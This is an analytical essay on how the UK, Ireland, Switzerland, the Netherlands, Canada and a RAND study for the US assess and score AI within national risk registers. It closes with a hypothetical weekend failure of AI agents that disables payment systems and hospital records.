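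Reports of near misses could eventually help officials score likelihood by giving them something to count. If operators reported 40 near misses a year and one in every 1,000 turned into a serious incident, the chance of at least one serious incident over five years would be about 18%, which scores 4 for likelihood. If the ratio were one in 10,000, the chance would be about 2% and the score would be 3. Officials would still have to judge the ratio at first, and both the ratio and the number of near misses could change quickly as more organisations used agents. Even so, a range of 2% to 18% would be narrower than some current disagreements among experts.

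Other measures in October aimed to make incidents less likely or less damaging. In two pilots, officials had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of government code, and Narayan announced an urgent extension of the programme. The AI Security Institute was testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon. The government would also explore ways to independently verify developers' claims about their systems. An AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance leads the wider work and reports to the prime minister. Vallance had criticised the NSRA's two-year outlook when he was chief scientific adviser.

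In a speech on the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) argued that the government needs expert institutions as well as laws. He recalled that early laws to protect child factory workers achieved little until Parliament created inspectors to enforce them in 1833. The country's experience with pandemic influenza supports his argument, since ranking it high on the risk matrix did not ensure that the country was prepared.

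The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) was published on 16 November. It has sections on risk assessment and on chronic and acute risks, but none of its section headings mentions AI. In the same month, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) carried a warning that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Officials also assess the likelihood of cyber attacks over two years, and their estimate of 5–25% is for a reasonable worst case. The warning doesn't contradict that estimate, because many AI-powered attacks would be milder. But it gives officials a reason to review the estimate, and the continuous process allows them to do so before the next edition.

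## How other countries' national assessments treat AI

Other countries' assessments differ in how they treat AI. Ireland's *National Risk Assessment 2024* gives it its own entry. In Switzerland, the Federal Office for Civil Protection's report on the national risk analysis, *Bericht zur nationalen Risikoanalyse* (2026), mentions AI but does not score it. In the Netherlands, three security bodies, AIVD, MIVD and NCTV, published a separate study on AI, *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* (2024). The Government of Canada compiled an *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023). In the United States, the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) by the research organisation RAND assesses AI alongside other possible global catastrophes.

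| Country | Document | Who wrote it | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | List of 24 strategic risks, 2024 | Department of the Taoiseach (prime minister), with other departments | Own entry, without a score |
| Switzerland | National risk analysis, February 2026 | Federal Office for Civil Protection | A driver of other risks, and not among the 44 scored hazards |
| Netherlands | Analysis of AI and national security, December 2024 | Two intelligence services and the national security coordinator | Sole subject, treated mainly as a driver of existing threats |
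| Canada | AI risk inventory, May 2023 | Federal government | Sole subject |
| United States | Global catastrophic risk assessment, 2024 | RAND, under a 2022 Act | One of six hazards |

### Ireland's unscored list

Ireland lists "Artificial Intelligence and other advanced technologies" as a technological risk, alongside energy security, digital exclusion, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The equivalent entry a year earlier, in the Department of the Taoiseach's *National Risk Assessment 2023* (2024), was "disruptive technology", though Irish officials already discussed AI in that edition. Ní Aodha reported their concern in *AI could displace jobs and undermine social cohesion, report warns* that AI could reshape jobs, or help people create conspiracy theories that lead to political instability.

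Neither of those harms has a clear beginning, so both would be hard to place on a matrix. The Irish format avoids this problem because entries don't need a scenario, and officials consider risks over the "short, medium and long term" without specifying a number of years. The list can also be changed quickly. The public consultation for the 2024 edition lasted less than four weeks.

Irish officials want the list to start political discussion and guard against "group think". As evidence that it works, they cite having raised Brexit in 2014 and housing in 2015. Those are fair examples, but officials chose them afterwards. A list of two dozen broad subjects will include some that turn out to matter, and without probabilities nobody can check whether officials worried about the right ones. The list also doesn't help a finance minister decide whether AI deserves more money than digital exclusion.

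Ireland has a second assessment for that kind of comparison. The OECD's *Country case study Ireland* describes two processes called the National Risk Assessment, the prime minister's list and one that the Department of Defence produces every three years. The Irish Times' *‘Mass influx’ of refugees due to European war seen as potential risk* (2024) reports that disruption from commercial drones was rated highly likely, while tsunamis and space weather were rated "low-probability, high-impact". The division between the two assessments resembles Britain's separation of chronic from acute risks and has the same weakness for AI, which can be both chronic and acute.

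### Switzerland's scored hazards

The Swiss analysis is much closer to the British one, and Swiss officials drew on British work in designing it. They begin with a long catalogue of hazards, select some for detailed study, write scenarios and ask experts to score them.

The first stage of Switzerland's national risk analysis is a catalogue of possible hazards, and AI is not one of them. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Katalog der Gefährdungen* (2023) lists 107 hazards, from hail to the destruction of cultural property. It discusses AI in a chapter on trends, as its current example of a development about which little is known. The catalogue says that AI and autonomous IT systems could create significant risks for society if people abused them or used them incorrectly, and it also mentions warfare. But it says it is too early to describe the harm reliably, as it does for nanotechnology.

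The catalogue could have included AI even without a precedent. It admits hazards that could appear within ten years, and the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026) allows detailed study of anything with the potential to cause a disaster, such as a solar storm or an attack with a radioactive bomb. The stated reason for leaving AI out was a lack of information. That was reasonable in 2023, but leaving AI out also makes the missing information harder to get, because the expert workshops are one of the main ways the office produces it. The office usually revises the catalogue every five or six years, so the next edition may not appear until 2028 or 2029, though the office can add new hazards to the matrices sooner.

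In the 2026 report, Swiss officials say AI changes other risks. Automated control of power grids and other critical infrastructure can make them more resilient, but it also increases the risk of system-wide failures and targeted cyber attacks. AI and autonomous weapons are also changing armed conflict. The part of the report that planners would find easiest to use is a diagram that rates the influence of five trends on nine hazards as weak, moderate or strong. AI is not one of the five trends, although digitalisation and "unmanned systems and autonomous robotics" are. The Center for Security Studies' *Trend Analysis Civil Protection 2035* (2024), which is used in the Swiss work, does have a chapter on big data and AI.

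If the office did score an AI accident, it would use its eight likelihood classes for non-malicious hazards, most of which are described by what has already happened. The lowest class, for hazards with "only isolated, if any, known events worldwide", corresponds to less than once in 30,000 years. An unprecedented AI accident would fit that description even if experts thought it had a 5% chance of happening in the next ten years. That probability belongs five classes higher, among events that have "occurred in Switzerland before, but possibly several generations ago". Experts can give a number instead of choosing a class, but the descriptions would still encourage them to treat a new risk as rare.

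Swiss officials do not estimate the likelihood of malicious acts. They argue that attackers are unpredictable, threats change quickly and there are too few cases to base an estimate on. Experts instead rate plausibility from 1 to 5 by averaging one rating for the intent and ability of possible attackers and another for the technical and organisational feasibility of the attack. Fast-changing threats and too few cases are equally good reasons not to estimate the likelihood of AI accidents, but the present rules would still require an estimate for them.

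The plausibility method can record how AI helps attackers in its feasibility score. In the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *What risks is Switzerland exposed to?* (2026), the cyber scenario is a series of attacks on government and business over several months. Experts called it only "somewhat plausible", partly because combining attacks on several sectors would be so complex. AI could make that easier. If an attack scored 2 for both intent and feasibility, and AI raised feasibility to 4, the average would rise from 2 to 3 and the attack would become "quite plausible". Assessors could see from the two scores what had changed, which is harder with a single percentage.

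Switzerland needs separate matrices for malicious and other hazards, so readers cannot directly compare a cyber attack with an earthquake. The brochure's ranking of the ten largest risks by expected annual loss contains no attacks, presumably because the plausibility ratings given to attacks cannot be multiplied by a sum of money.

Swiss officials also convert harm into money, valuing each death at 7.4 million Swiss francs. This removes one of the British matrix's worst faults, which is that it would put an AI accident that killed 2,000 people in the same top impact row as one that killed two million. The Swiss method would count the deaths alone as 14.8 billion francs in the first case and 14.8 trillion in the second. This advantage depends on experts estimating the number of deaths. If they only choose the top class, which covers anything above 10,000, the method counts 17,000 deaths.

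The office is unlikely to score an accident on the larger scale anyway. It outlines "significant", "major" and "extreme" versions of each hazard, but scores only the major one. It considers extreme versions "barely conceivable in Switzerland". Scoring every hazard at the same level of intensity makes them easier to compare, but leaves out the outcomes that cause the most concern about AI.

The choice of hazards can matter more than this arithmetic. In February 2026, the Swiss office dropped its scenario for a data centre outage, saying the hazard was less critical than it had been five years earlier. Five months later, British officials added disruption to data infrastructure to their register. The two governments use similar methods, but they disagreed about whether to include one of the scenarios closest to a large AI failure.

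### Separate studies in the Netherlands and Canada

The main Dutch assessment is the 2022 *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* by the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, a network of research bodies and other organisations. The Dutch government's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* confirms that this assessment, and the security strategy built on it, are still the framework for the whole government. The *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse* discusses four subjects that cut across the individual threats, and AI is not one of them. The four are hybrid threats, climate change, the energy transition and social tensions.

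The Dutch method has two categories that would suit AI, "dormant threats" and "wild cards". A growing dependence on a few AI systems could go in the first and a sudden loss of control in the second, and neither would have to resemble a conventional disaster such as a flood. The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid also updates its work between full assessments. Its *National Security Trend Analysis 2024* (2025) follows developments in each threat theme.

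The Dutch general and military intelligence services and the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security studied how AI affects each of the country's six national security interests. Their analysis of territorial security covered AI in warfare and hackers' use of language models, and their analysis of economic security covered dependence on large technology companies and on the countries that supply AI. Their main conclusion, according to Security Management's *AI versterkt bestaande dreigingen voor nationale veiligheid*, was that AI "very probably" strengthens existing threats.

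That probability describes a trend, so even if it is right, a hospital can't use it to estimate the chance of an emergency in the next five years. But a register made up of emergencies would probably miss dependence on foreign suppliers, which can weaken a country for years without any incident. The Dutch study also differs from the British requirement that each department show how AI worsens its own risks. A single team can apply one standard to every threat, but its study starts to go out of date as soon as it is published. British departments have to keep reviewing how AI affects their risks, though some will know much less about AI than others.

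The Canadian inventory was for official use only but became public among the documents of an inquiry into foreign interference. Officials wrote in it that AI had already harmed people, that some future hazards were "likely unavoidable", and that unexpected leaps in capability could lead to "moments of strategic surprise".

Swiss and Canadian officials, writing in the same year, agreed that the future of AI was very uncertain. The Swiss saw this as a reason to wait before listing AI, while the Canadians included the uncertainty in their description of the risk. The Canadian approach seems more useful, because a planner who expects surprises can at least avoid plans that work only for today's systems. The inventory's statements are also so general that they would give an attacker very little help, which is relevant to Britain's private AI Risk Register.

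### Catastrophic risk and threat assessments in the United States

In 2022, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. A global catastrophe is an event serious enough to harm or set back civilisation worldwide, and an existential one could cause human extinction. This threshold is far higher than that of any national register discussed here, and the period is much longer than the five years Britain uses for accidents.

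RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) covers six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics, and supervolcanoes. The evidence for these differs greatly. If geologists found traces of ten eruptions of a certain size in the past million years, they could estimate one every 100,000 years, or a 0.03% chance over 30 years. Astronomers can similarly use craters and sky surveys to estimate how often impacts occur.

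There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency, as there is for asteroid impacts. Ten safe years would not rule out even a very high risk, let alone distinguish a 1% annual chance from 0.01%. If the chance were 26% a year, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance of ten years without a catastrophe. Past years are also a weaker guide to AI risk than to asteroid risk, because AI systems change from year to year and the rate of asteroid impacts hardly changes.

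RAND's researchers therefore had to reason about how AI might cause a catastrophe. They considered how it might contribute to nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage; disrupt governments, economies and critical infrastructure; or lead to "global human disempowerment", in which people lose control over their future. They also discussed how hard AI errors can be to detect and correct, how fast the technology might improve, and how uncertain the size and timing of the risk are.

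RAND's list already included nuclear war and pandemics. Although the study treats AI as a separate hazard, much of the danger from AI comes through the other hazards, so anyone adding up the risks would have to avoid counting an AI-assisted pandemic twice. Disempowerment doesn't obviously fit any of the other five categories and would be easy to miss without an entry for AI. Including such risks is the main advantage of a separate study of catastrophes. Its disadvantage is that it excludes incidents that would be disastrous for one country but not for civilisation.

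The Annual Threat Assessment, which American intelligence agencies prepare for Congress, concentrates on the intentions and capabilities of foreign states and groups. A risk register, by contrast, starts with harm at home, whether the cause is an enemy, an accident or the weather, and usually assigns a department to prepare for it. So an accident at an American AI company would fit in a register but has no natural place in a threat assessment.

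*2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, a commentary by the think tank BISI, says that US intelligence agencies consider leadership in AI and chip manufacturing central to American security. BISI argues that the administration's cuts to federal technology research contradict this view. In the agencies' view, the danger is largely that a rival gets ahead, which is a reason to develop AI faster, whereas a risk register entry on loss of control would be a reason for more caution. Both dangers may be real, but a government that formally assesses only one will tend to hear either the case for speed or the case for caution, and not both.

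### How the designs would handle the same incident

The differences are easiest to see in a hypothetical case where AI agents used by thousands of companies malfunction over one weekend and disable payment systems and hospital records across a country.

Ministers would have learned from Ireland's strategic list that AI was a risk, but not what to prepare for. Swiss planners would have scenarios and harm estimates for some similar disruptions, such as a mobile network outage, but no instructions for finding and stopping the agents. Readers of the Dutch study would at least know that the country depended on a few technology companies. The incident would probably be too small for RAND's assessment, unless it spread around the world and people could not stop it.

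Emergency planners need a specific scenario to rehearse. Officials could write one without first settling the argument about catastrophe by following the Swiss practice of outlining three intensities. They could describe regional, national and extreme failures of AI agents, then score the national version using estimates of harm from past IT outages. They could leave the extreme version unscored and examine it over a longer period with a study like RAND's.
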